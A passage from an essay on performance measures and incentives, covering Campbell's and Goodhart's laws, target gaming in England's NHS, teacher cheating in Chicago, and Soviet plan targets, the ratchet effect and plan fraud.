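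A supervisor can also reward good work that nobody can count. Lincoln Electric was well known for its piece rates, but Gibbons notes that about half of a worker's pay there was a bonus based on the supervisor's opinion of the worker's cooperation, innovation and dependability. Courts can't enforce a promise to judge people fairly, so these arrangements last only while both sides value their reputations enough to keep their word. A leader's sincerity helps here, as long as supervisors see enough of the work to judge it.

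### When rewarding A makes sense

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, object that much of what Kerr calls folly is good sense, because organizations often have to serve conflicting goals. A police department may officially see itself as a crime-fighting force, although much of its work amounts to social work. Rewarding only crime-fighting would harm both the officers and the public. In Eastern Europe in the 1990s, people responsible for cleaning up the environment might have had to support a highly polluting factory for a time to achieve their long-term goals. In a matrix structure, where employees answer both to a product manager and to the head of their specialty, nobody can make the two sets of demands fully consistent.

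Boettger and Greer would rather train people to handle inconsistent demands than expect organizations to eliminate those demands. They reject Kerr's ideal of an organization in which "no one needs goodness" as impossible to achieve and demeaning to the people in it.

They are right that a reward system can look foolish when judged by a single goal or at a single moment. But their police example is arguably not a folly in Kerr's sense, because a chief who rewards social work is rewarding something the department needs, even if the official goal omits it. Their advice is also harder to apply when the leader can't reward one of the goals. In the worked example, the employee was willing to do both tasks until the leader paid for one of them. Training could help if it left staff committed enough to the unmeasured task to resist the bonus, which is easier when the bonus is small.

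Manzoni (2008), in *On the folly of hoping for A*, criticizes much of the accounting and control literature after Kerr for reducing the reward system to incentive pay and largely ignoring the other ways companies influence behavior. Manzoni also reviews work in economics and psychology suggesting that relying heavily on incentives may be self-fulfilling. For instance, employees whose managers assume they work only for the bonus could begin to do so. Kerr's own idea of a reward was much broader than pay and included getting home alive, good grades and the respect of one's parents.

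### Is the leader only a fortunate bystander?

Kerr thinks that a leader whose staff do well without formal rewards is only a fortunate bystander. If he is right, a leader's good intentions matter only through the formal rewards the leader sets up.

The multitask model partly supports Kerr. The employee's willingness to work 10 hours is an assumption of the model, and nothing the leader does causes it. A real leader who depends on such willingness is lucky to have it and may lose it when staff leave. But Kerr's conclusion is too strong, partly because he counts only formal rewards as the leader's influence. Leaders also choose whom to hire and how to train them, and a supervisor's praise can matter to people even when it doesn't affect their pay.

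Even with the employee's willingness fixed, the leader in the example makes a large difference. The leader decides how to divide the 10 hours, and one who mistakenly asks for 9 hours on the measured task and 1 on the other gets a result worth 2√9 = 6 instead of 10. The leader also has to decide against the bonus, which may be difficult in practice because the bonus would raise the time spent on the measured task from 5 hours to 12, and the damage wouldn't appear in any figure. A leader who cared only about the reported number would offer the bonus, and even one who wanted the real result would refuse it only if they understood what it would do to the work they couldn't measure.

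## Indicators corrupted by the decisions that depend on them

In the example of the employee with two tasks, a bonus destroyed everything of value even though the measure was perfectly accurate. Real measures are seldom that accurate, and they can become less so once people's jobs depend on them. Campbell proposed what he called "pessimistic laws" about this, which people now usually treat as a single law, Campbell's law. The more a quantitative indicator is used to make social decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor."

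The first claim is that the indicator stops being accurate, so that a mayor can no longer tell from the crime figures how much crime there is. The second is that the work itself suffers, because the police do their job differently to improve the figures. Either can happen without the other. A clerk who changes a date on a form falsifies the record but may leave the service as it was, while a school that drops music to make time for test practice may report its scores honestly. A leader can deal with the clerk by checking records more carefully, but checking won't get the school to restore its music lessons.

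### Votes, burglaries and test scores

Campbell begins with Chicago, where officials took elaborate precautions against voting fraud but few over the census. People still distrusted the election returns and trusted the census, even though it missed many young Black men. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. For decades, officials had even neglected the constitutional requirement to redraw electoral districts after each census.

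The comparison is suggestive, but elections and censuses differ in many other ways. Campbell also mentions an indicator that fits his law less well, the American cost-of-living index. He says that decision-makers already relied on it, but that it seems relatively immune to distortion. A likely reason is that the government statisticians who compile it don't lose their jobs when prices rise. If so, heavy use of an indicator may do little harm as long as the people who supply the figures have nothing to gain from distorting them.

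Some American cities judged their police departments by the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved, so the police had something to gain by raising it. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found that officers could do this by not recording a citizen's complaint, or by waiting to record it until they had solved the case. This was hard to detect because nobody else kept a list of complaints. Officers could also use plea bargaining. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and each confession raised the clearance rate. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. The case supports both of Campbell's claims, since the clearance rate rose without detectives solving more cases, and the courts gave shorter sentences to people who had admitted to more crimes.

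In Texarkana, private contractors used teaching machines and individual instruction to teach children who were behind at school. The contractors' pay depended on how much each child's test score improved, and they taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. They pointed out in their defense that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Most observers were scandalized, but the contractors were right about what their contract rewarded. Campbell thought achievement tests might well be good indicators when teachers taught for general competence, but that they lost this value when the score became the goal.

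### The body count

The Vietnam body count is the most troubling of these cases for a sincere leader because officials introduced it to make reporting more honest. It covered only bodies the enemy had left on the battlefield, and officials accepted that this would probably understate enemy losses.

The military then began judging battalions and other units by the count. According to Campbell, this created a new goal of having bodies to count, which units pursued alongside or instead of older goals such as holding territory. Senior officers passed the pressure down to field commanders. People of both sexes and many ages fought in the guerrilla war, so an observer who could verify that there was a body often could not tell whether the person had been an enemy fighter.

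Campbell even explains the massacre of civilians at My Lai this way, saying that Lieutenant Calley was trying to get bodies for a weekly effectiveness report. He gives no evidence about what Calley was thinking, and a massacre can have many other causes. His account of how the body count became a target is more plausible. Managers who want to compare units like a figure that anyone can check, so the effort to make reporting more honest also made the count more tempting to use as a target.

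Campbell says his evidence is mostly anecdotal, and he picked his cases to illustrate the problem. They show that indicators can become corrupt in this way, but not how often it happens or how much of a typical reported improvement is false.

### Goodhart's law and plain bad luck

The economist Charles Goodhart came to a similar conclusion in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) quotes him as saying that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes." It explains that people change their conduct when they know their data will be used to control them. But a measure can also mislead when nobody manipulates it. Suppose half of the variation in hospitals' results is luck, and a ministry picks out the hospitals that scored 10 points above average this year. On average these hospitals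 are really only 5 points better, so next year their lead will shrink to about 5 points even if everyone is honest. The same effect can make an ineffective program look good. Campbell mentions rumors that some remedial programs admitted only the children with the lowest scores on a first test. Some of those children had just had a bad day and would have done better the next time without any help. A leader can largely remove the effect of luck by measuring for longer before choosing, but people who manipulate the figures will keep doing it for as long as they benefit.

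### Targets and gaming in the English health service

The best-studied targets are probably those of England's tax-funded National Health Service (NHS). Patients had faced long waits for decades, and Tony Blair's Labour Party had promised to shorten them before it won the 1997 election. From 2001 the government published a yearly star rating for each NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals or ambulances. The rating combined about 50 kinds of targets, but a few "key targets" mattered most. Managers of failing trusts risked public embarrassment and dismissal. Bevan and Hood call the system "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet output targets.

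From 1996, ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 percent of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some reached only about 40 percent that quickly. The standard became a key target in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70 percent.

Some of this improvement was false. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. In accurate records, the number of calls falls gradually as response times get longer. Some trusts instead had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff recorded times between eight and nine minutes as under eight. Trusts also started the clock at different points, and the share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent. Critics alleged that some trusts had moved ambulance depots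 from the countryside into towns. A trust that did this could report its times truthfully while people in rural areas waited longer.

Corrections of under a minute probably don't account for a rise from 40 to 70 percent on their own. But the looser definitions could have inflated the figure further, and Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was real.

Patient surveys provide a partial check on the times that hospital emergency departments reported. Hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer patients within four hours. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004, although more people were coming. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96 percent of patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 percent of surveyed patients said the same. Patients can misremember, and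 may start counting from a different moment. The surveys do suggest that the service improved, since only 69 percent of patients had reported a stay of under four hours two years earlier.

Bevan and Hood list some of the ways in which hospitals met their emergency targets:

- Some brought in extra staff and canceled operations during the period when officials were measuring performance.
- Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of seeing them within four hours. This tied up ambulances that other people might have needed.
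- Some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds, because another target limited how long a patient could wait on a trolley for a bed.

Extra staff would have been a real improvement if they had stayed. Turning a trolley into a bed is pure gaming.

Auditors found similar problems with waiting lists for planned treatment, as investigators later did at American veterans' hospitals. The National Audit Office reported in 2001 that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Junior staff following an incorrect procedure had made some of the changes, but others looked deliberate. Another public auditor made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 and found reporting errors at 19, but deliberate misreporting at only three.

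Possibly the worst harm that Bevan and Hood describe occurred at a major hospital that met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and this is probably an underestimate. The multitask model predicts this behavior. It didn't require any false figures, so an auditor who checked only the waiting times of new patients would have found nothing wrong.

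### Units that share the leader's goals and still game

Bevan and Hood sort organizations into four types by how they respond to targets. "Saints" report their own failures even when nobody asks. One London trust drew attention to its poor results in heart and lung transplants and voluntarily suspended the program. "Honest triers" don't volunteer bad news, but they don't distort the figures. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the goals of the people in charge but game the targets when they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs" reject those goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing.

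Reactive gamers matter most here because they already accept the purpose, so a leader can't stop them by persuading everyone of it. In the studies that Bevan and Hood review, between 7 and 33 percent of units had gamed a target. These figures are rough, since nobody checked the data systematically. Bevan and Hood also fear that the proportion grows over time. An honest hospital that sees its neighbor win a better rating with doctored figures may start to doctor its own.

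During the 2005 election campaign, a voter asked Blair about his government's target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. To meet it, many practices had stopped booking appointments more than 48 hours ahead. Blair reportedly didn't know how to respond. He can hardly have wanted that result, but the target had helped to produce it.

### Did patients really wait less?

To find out how much of the improvement was real, researchers need to know what would have happened without the targets. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) uses Scotland to estimate this. England and Scotland had a common health policy until 1999, when Scotland gained control of its own health service. England then set a maximum wait of 18 months for planned hospital treatment, to be met by March 2001, and lowered it in stages to six months by the end of 2005. Scotland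 kept a looser system in which poor performance carried little penalty.

Propper and colleagues compared how waits changed in England and Scotland between 1997 and early 2004, leaving out the transitional year. Relative to Scotland, England's average wait fell by 13 days, and its 90th-percentile wait, which only one patient in ten exceeds, fell by 55 days. The shortest waits grew by about a day. English hospitals also admitted 11 percent more patients for planned treatment than the Scottish trend would predict, so they did more than reorder the waiting list.

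Their estimates imply that more than half of the 13 days came from waits getting longer in Scotland rather than shorter in England. The result depends on the assumption that English waits would also have lengthened without the targets. Propper and colleagues note that Wales and Northern Ireland, which also had no such regime, showed trends like Scotland's, so the assumption is reasonable.

Propper and colleagues used hospitals' admission records to measure the time between the decision to admit a patient and the admission itself. This helps to exclude the common trick of suspending patients from the list. Hospitals could suspend patients who were not medically ready or couldn't attend, and the official figures left out the time they spent suspended, but suspensions shouldn't have shortened the waits the researchers measured. Hospitals could also remove patients from the list altogether, and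 those who were never admitted wouldn't appear in the admission records.

Hospitals suspended and removed more patients from their waiting lists when they were under pressure. For each additional percentage point of patients who would miss the target unless treated that quarter, hospitals admitted just under 1 percent more patients, but also suspended about 2 percent more and removed almost 3 percent more. Some of these patients had presumably moved away, recovered or gone elsewhere, and a hospital under pressure has a good reason to update its list. Propper and colleagues conclude that this was either better management or too rare to affect patients' health overall. However, they acknowledge that they measured the health only of patients whom hospitals treated. Those removed from the list may have had no hospital treatment, so the measure may have missed them.

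They found little sign that other care suffered. Hospitals didn't send planned patients home sooner or admit fewer emergencies than the comparison with Scotland would predict. The share of patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by a third of a percentage point relative to Scotland. The targets may not have caused that fall, because deaths were no lower at the hospitals under the most pressure, but care doesn't seem to have become more dangerous.

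Other research is less reassuring. A study of 161 English trusts, described in OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, found that trusts with shorter average waits had more patients return to hospital after discharge. They may have discharged some patients too early, but they may also have differed from other trusts in ways that explain the correlation. Medical Xpress (2023) reported a study of a later NHS target of 18 weeks. The researchers suggest that hospitals close to the target worked to meet it, while those further away saw no point in trying, though the study wasn't designed to establish motives. The pattern disappeared only in 2020–21 and 2021–22, when the pandemic put the target out of reach for nearly every hospital. Such a target gives hospitals no reason to hurry for a patient who has already waited 19 weeks.

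Propper and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the targets worked as well as they did. Most of society agreed that long waits were a problem, so the targets may have given staff a common mission. The government announced them years ahead and tightened them gradually, which encouraged hospitals to reorganize rather than look for quick fixes. The government also provided more money. A leader who wants to copy the English results would probably need more than the targets.

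### Shorter waits, false admissions and fewer deaths

Kelman and Friedman (2007), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, looked for harmful side effects of the four-hour target. They distinguished gaming from effort substitution, which is neglecting work that nobody measures. Using data from all 155 English hospital trusts with emergency departments, they found that waits fell dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of any side effect that critics had predicted.

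This result is partly compatible with Bevan and Hood's list of tricks, because inspectors and doctors' surveys can document tactics too rare or too local to show up in national data. A study of emergency departments from about the same time did find that the number of patients leaving peaked at four hours. The peak isn't necessarily evidence of gaming, because doctors hurrying to see patients before the deadline would also produce it.

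*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) studied what happened to patients near the deadline. By 2011 hospitals could owe a fine of about $300 for each patient who stayed too long, more than twice the average payment for an emergency patient. The researchers had no figures from before the target and no region without it to compare with, so they worked from the lengths of stays in 2011–13. They fitted a smooth curve to stays well short of four hours and well beyond it, then used the curve to estimate how many patients would have left at each point in between if there had been no deadline.

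The actual numbers had a very large spike at four hours. For the patients affected, the deadline shortened the stay by an estimated 19 minutes, or 21 in the version Gruber and colleagues published in 2023. It also led doctors to order more tests and made them about 12 percent more likely to admit these patients to the hospital. The extra admissions led to no measurable increase in inpatient treatment, so Gruber and colleagues interpret them as placeholders that let the hospital stop the clock. They still cost the government money, and total spending on the affected patients rose by about 5 percent.

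Deaths within 30 days nevertheless fell by 14 percent among these patients, or about 0.4 percentage points. Gruber and colleagues tested whether the additional admissions or the shorter waits were responsible. When wards were less crowded, the deadline caused more additional admissions but had about the same effect on waits, and the fall in deaths was no larger. Across diagnoses, the deadline's effect on waits varied while its effect on admissions did not, and the fall in deaths varied too. This suggests that the shorter waits, rather than the additional admissions, reduced deaths.

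The estimate holds only if the patients whom staff hurried through were similar to those who still stayed past four hours. If staff had hurried the healthiest patients, the deadline would look safer than it was. The two groups were similar in age and in how often they came by ambulance, though a slightly higher share of the hurried patients were women. The method also measures only the deadline's short-run effect, because it holds constant the extra staff and computer systems that hospitals had introduced to meet it.

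This suggests that a target can be gamed without failing. Hospitals almost certainly gamed the four-hour target, as the placeholder admissions suggest, but it still helped patients. The time a sick person waits for a doctor matters to their health, whereas a body count has no such connection with winning a war. Hospitals therefore found it hard to cut waits without doing some good.

### Cheating in Chicago classrooms

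The Chicago schools provide unusually direct evidence of how much of the improvement in test scores was real. American states had begun to judge schools by these scores, and NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* describes the stakes. In California, a teacher at a school with large gains could earn up to $25,000 extra, while elsewhere years of very low scores could force a school's entire staff to reapply for their jobs.

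In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for teachers and administrators who had cheated on standardized tests. They combined two signs: unexpected changes in a class's scores, such as a jump one year and a drop back the next, and suspicious patterns of answers, such as many children giving the same answers to the same block of questions. A good teacher can produce a jump in scores but is much less likely to produce both signs.

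Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year. Cheating also responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. They warn especially about "bright line" rules, which penalize a school just below a cutoff but not one just above it.

Jacob and Levitt's *Catching Cheating Teachers* describes a test of the method in the spring of 2002, when more than 100 classrooms took a second exam under close supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classes that the method had identified as likely cheaters. Classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers kept their gains, as did classes chosen at random.

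Most of the gains were therefore real, in that the children could repeat them, but those in the suspect classrooms were largely false. The retest could not show whether honest teachers had narrowed their lessons to what the exam covered, because children who had practiced only for the exam would do well on it twice. It provides good evidence about the accuracy of the scores but much less about what happened to education. It is also some evidence about the people in charge, since researchers could hardly have retested all those classes without the school system's cooperation, which it gave even though the most likely result was embarrassment.

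### Outsiders and watchdogs

Campbell wanted to study how people discover corrupted indicators and to build those methods into new programs. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator had uncovered the cheating. In a later experiment with teaching contractors, the Seattle teachers' union monitored the contractors. A union has an obvious motive to scrutinize a private company paid to do its members' work, so its vigilance doesn't depend on anyone's good character.

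The English evidence supports this idea. At five of the nine trusts that had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, the adjustments were discovered only after outside pressure. But Bevan and Hood also found an "audit hole." Many inspectors and regulators already oversaw NHS trusts, but nobody systematically checked the performance figures, many of which came from the trusts themselves. Bevan and Hood suspect that ministers may have preferred not to look because an audit could have spoiled good news.

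This makes it harder to say whether the English ministers were aligned leaders. They spent heavily to shorten waits, and public inspectors published much of the evidence of gaming. But a leader who has promised results to voters benefits from flattering figures, as a hospital manager does, so a watchdog needs to be independent of both the leader and the units. Bevan and Hood favor a separate body to collect and audit performance data. Researchers have since tested different kinds of audit in randomized trials.

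Bevan and Hood also suggest making it harder to prepare for the measurement. A health service could publish its standards but keep the timing of its checks unpredictable, just as drivers may know where the speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on. The case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients, illustrates why this could matter. Statisticians later showed that a check on death rates would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood point out that the check works on old data because Shipman didn't know anyone would use the data that way. If he had known the threshold, he would probably have kept his figures below it.

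Statistics can't replace visits. Inspectors of nursing homes in the United States and Australia get a useful tip from a member of staff on nearly every visit. Campbell championed experiments and measurement, but he also wanted evaluators to collect the opinions of a program's staff, clients and their families. When these opinions contradicted the numbers, he thought evaluators should treat the numbers as suspect until they understood why. The patient surveys in emergency departments are an example of such a contradiction.

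Another option is to reduce what people stand to lose. Campbell argued that researchers should evaluate policies and refuse to evaluate individual administrators, partly because administrators who fear for their careers will sabotage the evaluation. He also advised leaders to justify a program by the seriousness of the problem instead of promising that it would work, so that they could admit failure and try something else. Shaver and Staines replied that a leader who was this tentative about a program would get half-hearted work from everyone else. Campbell conceded the difficulty but didn't resolve it. If the English targets worked partly because of a confident public mission, they give this objection some support. But such a mission also gives leaders more reason to avoid finding out that the figures are wrong.

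### Would more indicators help?

Campbell assumed, as many others do, that several imperfect indicators would be safer than one. For example, a hospital's readmission rate might reveal that it cut waits by discharging people too soon. But he acknowledged that V. F. Ridgway had doubted this assumption in a 1956 article on the harmful effects of performance measures.

Ridgway reviewed cases in which organizations had used a single measure, several measures or a weighted combination, and found undesirable consequences from all three. According to a summary by the accounting professor James Martin, Ridgway objected to several separate measures because they leave each employee to work out the trade-offs. Someone who puts more effort into one area has to guess whether the organization gains more there than it loses elsewhere. A combined score removes the guesswork by giving each measure an explicit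 weight, but the weights have to be right. Suppose a score gives equal weight to speed and quality, and staff can raise speed by 10 points with a week's work but need a year to raise quality by as much. Staff who care only about the score will work on speed, even though the leader included quality in it.

The English star ratings show that Ridgway's worry was reasonable. They drew on about 50 kinds of targets, but trusts concentrated on the few that mattered most. The targets didn't include the eye hospital's follow-up appointments. One study that Bevan and Hood cite found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its intensive care. Adding a measure can close a particular loophole, but the measures are unlikely to cover everything a hospital does.

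An additional indicator may be more useful as a check if nobody's rating depends on it. The surveys of emergency patients were informative partly because hospitals had less reason to influence them. If the government had awarded stars for the survey results, staff might have coached patients on what to write. Campbell predicted similar problems for opinion surveys in general, including campaigns to influence the answers and an equivalent of stuffing ballot boxes.

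However, as Austin warned, staff may not believe a promise to keep a measure out of decisions. Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* credits Ridgway with the point that staff are likely to read even measures intended purely for information as definitions of what matters in their job. They have some grounds for doing so. A review of British public services, *Perversity in public service performance measurement* (2005), found that organizations give many reasons for measuring performance, but that control is the dominant one. A leader who wants a new indicator to serve as a reliable independent check may have to go for years without rewarding or punishing anyone based on it, even when the results are bad.

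## Soviet plan targets and the limits of enforcement

The Soviet economy is a good test of whether leaders can stop units from gaming their targets if they have enough power to punish it. A Soviet factory director who lied about meeting a target could go to prison, and courts sentenced a few people to death for it, while an English hospital manager who missed a key target risked public embarrassment and dismissal. The Soviet state also owned the factories and ran separate agencies for statistics, party discipline and police work whose job was to tell its leaders the truth.

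### From the Politburo to the factory and back

The Politburo, the Communist Party's highest committee, set the broad priorities. Planners turned these into output quotas for ministries and regions, and the ministries and local authorities divided the quotas among factories, farms and offices, which then reported their output back up. Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, explains that the rewards and reputations of most managers and officials depended on the ratio of output to plan. A ministry or region looked successful only if its factories and farms did, so the officials who received a director's report usually hoped for the same number as the director.

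According to the economist Joseph Berliner, whom Harrison cites, a director whose factory fell one percentage point short of its monthly plan lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200 percent. Berliner drew on the testimony of Soviet emigrants. With basic pay of 1,000 rubles and a 30 percent bonus, for example, a director got 1,000 rubles for reporting 99 percent of the plan and 1,300 for reporting 100. Other members of the management team shared the bonus, so they had reason to help. This is an extreme case of the "bright line" rules that Jacob and Levitt warned about after studying Chicago's schools.

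Directors often missed their targets through no fault of their own, because supplies failed to arrive or because superiors could suddenly raise a quota. Many directors hid spare workers and materials as insurance, but one whose reserves ran out had to admit failure or find another way to reach 100 percent.

### Tons, items and rubles

Planners had to express each quota in some unit, and every unit left out something that mattered about the product. The usual illustration is a nail factory that makes only tiny nails when its quota is a number of nails, and only huge ones when planners switch to weight. The story is probably closer to a joke than to a record of events. The Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil* published a cartoon of a factory that had met its plan with one gigantic nail. An American magazine reported a milder version in 1957 and placed it in the city of Kuibyshev, but a magazine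 anecdote is weak evidence that the factory existed.

The economist Alec Nove wrote that Soviet sheet steel was notoriously heavy and thick because targets were set by weight, and a maker of chemical equipment avoided switching to better models because they weighed less. Targets for the number of items encouraged factories to make small ones. One secondhand account describes a shoe factory that made 100,000 pairs for young boys because it could cut more pairs from the same leather, although people needed men's shoes in a range of sizes.

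Party investigators documented a similar problem with housing in the city of Cheliabinsk. Khrushchev, the party leader, had promised in 1957 to end the housing shortage within 10 to 12 years. In the last days of 1960, city leaders accepted as finished 36 apartment blocks, totaling 50,000 square meters, that lacked floors, plaster, water and heating. Some had no roof. The city had done the same in earlier years, and repairing the housing it added in 1959 cost 11 million rubles. City officials nevertheless shared a million-ruble bonus for completing the 1959 plan.

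Most industrial quotas were in rubles, which let planners add up unlike goods. But gross output counted some goods more than once. Suppose a mill sells 60 rubles' worth of steel to a plant that turns it into a 100-ruble machine. Together they report 160 rubles of output, but the machine's buyer gets only 100 rubles' worth. CIA analysts concluded that double counting exaggerated Soviet growth, and that the pricing of new products exaggerated it even more, because it let factories pass off higher prices as higher output. Harrison's files contain a small example from 1952, when a furniture factory reported its output at provisional prices higher than those later confirmed.

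Soviet leaders knew about these distortions. In *On Improving Industrial Management*, Kosygin (1965), the head of the government, told the party's Central Committee that the target for gross output "does not stimulate the enterprise to produce goods which are really needed." He said that factories often fulfilled the plan by making poor goods that nobody bought.

### Why a factory might avoid beating its plan

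The way planners chose the next target caused another problem, which a better unit of measurement would not have solved. Last year's output is good evidence of what a factory can do, so planners commonly raised the target after a good year. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls this practice an almost universal feature of economic planning. It produces the ratchet effect, in which factories produce less than they could because good results today raise tomorrow's target.

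A simple version of the model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a factory produces x when its target is q, and earns a bonus of b(x − q). Planners then raise next year's target by a fraction λ of this year's excess:

next year's target = q + λ(x − q).

One extra unit of output earns b now. It also raises next year's target by λ, which costs the factory λb if its later output stays the same. The higher target leaves a smaller excess next year, so part of the increase wears off, and the year after that the target is higher by only λ(1 − λ). At a discount rate of r, the losses from all future years add up to

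λb/(1 + r) + λ(1 − λ)b/(1 + r)² + λ(1 − λ)²b/(1 + r)³ + … = λb/(r + λ).

The extra unit is therefore really worth

b − λb/(r + λ) = b·r/(r + λ).

If r is 0.1 and λ is 0.4, this comes to b × 0.1/0.5, or one fifth of b, so the ratchet cancels four fifths of the reward. The table shows what happens when one extra unit earns a bonus of 100 rubles.

| Year | Rise in target (units) | Change in bonus (rubles) | Value today (rubles) |
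|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 0 | +100 | +100 |
| Next year | 0.4 | −40 | −36.4 |
| Year after | 0.24 | −24 | −19.8 |
| Third year | 0.144 | −14.4 | −10.8 |
| All later years | shrinking | −21.6 | −13 |
| Total | | 0 | 20 |

Before discounting, the factory's later losses add up to the entire bonus, so it gains only by having the money early. A director who expects to change jobs soon has less reason to hold back, because a successor will face the higher targets.

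Harrison's archival evidence fits this account. In 16 cases, investigators recorded the percentage of the plan that a manager had falsely claimed to fulfill. No manager claimed less than 100 percent, and the median claim was 100.9 percent, even though the state rewarded overfulfillment generously. Managers could have invented any figure, but most chose one that would do little to raise the next target. They may also have thought that a larger lie would be easier to detect.

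Soviet planners tried to get more honest plans from factories. Kosygin wanted incentives for factories to accept higher targets, and economists studied a later scheme that let a factory adjust its own target. As usually described, the scheme rewards a factory most for promising exactly what it can produce. Suppose planners suggest a target of 100 units. The factory earns 3 rubles for each unit it promises above that and 2 for each unit it produces beyond its promise, but loses 4 for each unit it falls short. A factory that can make 110 units earns 30 rubles if it promises 110. If it promises 100 and still makes 110, it earns only 20. It also earns 20 if it promises 120, because it gains 60 for the higher promise but loses 40 for falling 10 units short.

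The scheme works for a single year, but planners can use the factory's honest promise to set the next suggested target. If they raise it to 110, the same output will earn nothing extra. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole point out in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983) that earlier models, including Weitzman's, assumed that planners commit in advance to a rule for changing the scheme. In practice planners usually didn't. In their two-period model, a factory is either more or less productive, and only the factory knows which. The more strongly planners suspect that the factory is unproductive, the more profit a productive factory can keep. A productive factory therefore has a reason to produce less at first, and planners may have to pay more for early output to get it to reveal its productivity.

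In this model, even a sensible planner's sincere wish for better results helps cause factories to hide their capacity. The planner wants more goods for less money, so it is reasonable to ask a factory for more after learning that it can provide them. The factory expects this and hides what it can produce. The remedy is for the planner to promise not to act on some of what they learn.

The ratchet effect can also arise in capitalist firms (Bhaskar 2014), but rising targets don't always cause it. In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) used nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 to study high-level managers and executives. Firms raised targets after good performance, but managers who had performed well found their next target easier to meet, so Matějka and colleagues reject the hypothesis that the ratchet weakened their incentives. The pattern was stronger where long-term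 commitments were more credible. Firms that keep their promises may be able to raise targets by less than a manager has improved, so the manager still benefits from having done well. The study measured how difficult managers thought their targets were, and it doesn't cover ordinary workers or state planners.

### Output that existed only on paper

When a factory fell short, its director could add fictitious output to the report. Russians called these additions *pripiski*. Harrison (2016) shows in *pripiski (plan fraud)* that they were hard to hide from customers. In one example, a steelworks claims to have produced 100 tons but delivers 70. The buyer is 30 tons short and has its own plan to meet, so the fraud lasts only if the buyer keeps quiet.

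Buyers often signed for goods they hadn't received, because they could hope to get them later, while reporting a supplier might bring even worse service next time. In August 1943 a tank factory in Cheliabinsk reported that it had met its monthly plan, but it didn't finish the work until September 15, which left two weeks for September's tanks. The provincial party secretary learned of the shortfall and told the director to make it up quietly by October 5. On October 2 the factory reported to Moscow that it had met 100.3 percent of its September plan, but it didn't finish the work until October 15. The scheme was probably exposed because the factory won third prize in a national competition, and workers who knew the truth began to grumble.

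In other schemes the buyer took full part in the deception. Officials in the Ukrainian district of Ovruch were short of potatoes in November 1960, so a state purchasing office gave local farms receipts for 2,000 tons that the farms would supposedly deliver in spring. It paid them the state buying price of 340 rubles a ton. In spring the farms had no potatoes to deliver, so the people in eastern Ukraine who were supposed to eat them got none, and the farms had to "buy" the potatoes back at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton. The farms lost 720,000 rubles, but they could show that they had sold their quota, and the purchasing office could show that it had bought and resold the potatoes at the planned profit.

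Harrison used two sets of records from archives that had been closed in the Soviet period. One contains summaries of 59 criminal trials from 1946–47. The other contains reports by the party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. The commission looked into 101 complaints of plan fraud from 1943 to 1962 and substantiated 88 of them.

| | Criminal trials | Substantiated party cases |
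|---|---|---|
| Cases | 59 | 88 |
| People accused | 163 | 454 |
| Average people per case | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Average fraud as a share of the plan | 25% | 22% |
| Average loss to the state (rubles) | 124,000 | 1.7 million |
| Average private gain (rubles) | 80,000 | 171,000 |

Many files lack some of these figures, and the plan shares come from only 10 trials and 29 party cases. Even so, the sums are large compared with the average monthly wage, which was about 570 rubles in 1946 and 1,000 in 1961. The party cases lasted seven or eight months on average, so they involved much more than rounding up at the end of a month.

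These are also only the frauds that someone reported and officials recorded. Emigrants told earlier researchers that small deceptions were routine and large ones rare because they were dangerous. Harrison thinks the many large cases in his files imply far more unrecorded small ones. This is plausible, but the archives can't confirm it directly.

Schemes in which sellers and buyers were full partners involved more than 12 people on average, while other kinds averaged five or fewer. In the largest case, 76 officials knew about the fraud. Trials with three to five defendants were unusually rare, and Harrison suggests that networks of about this size were best at avoiding detection. They could include the people needed to vouch for a false report without becoming so large that somebody was likely to talk. This inference is indirect because it rests on cases missing from the files.

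### Severe laws and lenient officials

In July 1946 the government issued a secret decree that called plan fraud a "criminal, anti-state practice" and condemned prosecutors and courts for being soft on it. Courts convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted between October 1946 and January 1947. Most went to prison, and four received death sentences. When courts gave lighter sentences, officials in Moscow criticized the decisions and appealed them. Judges punished conspiracy especially harshly. Each additional defendant added about a year to the longest sentence in a case, after allowing for the size of the fraud and other differences between cases.

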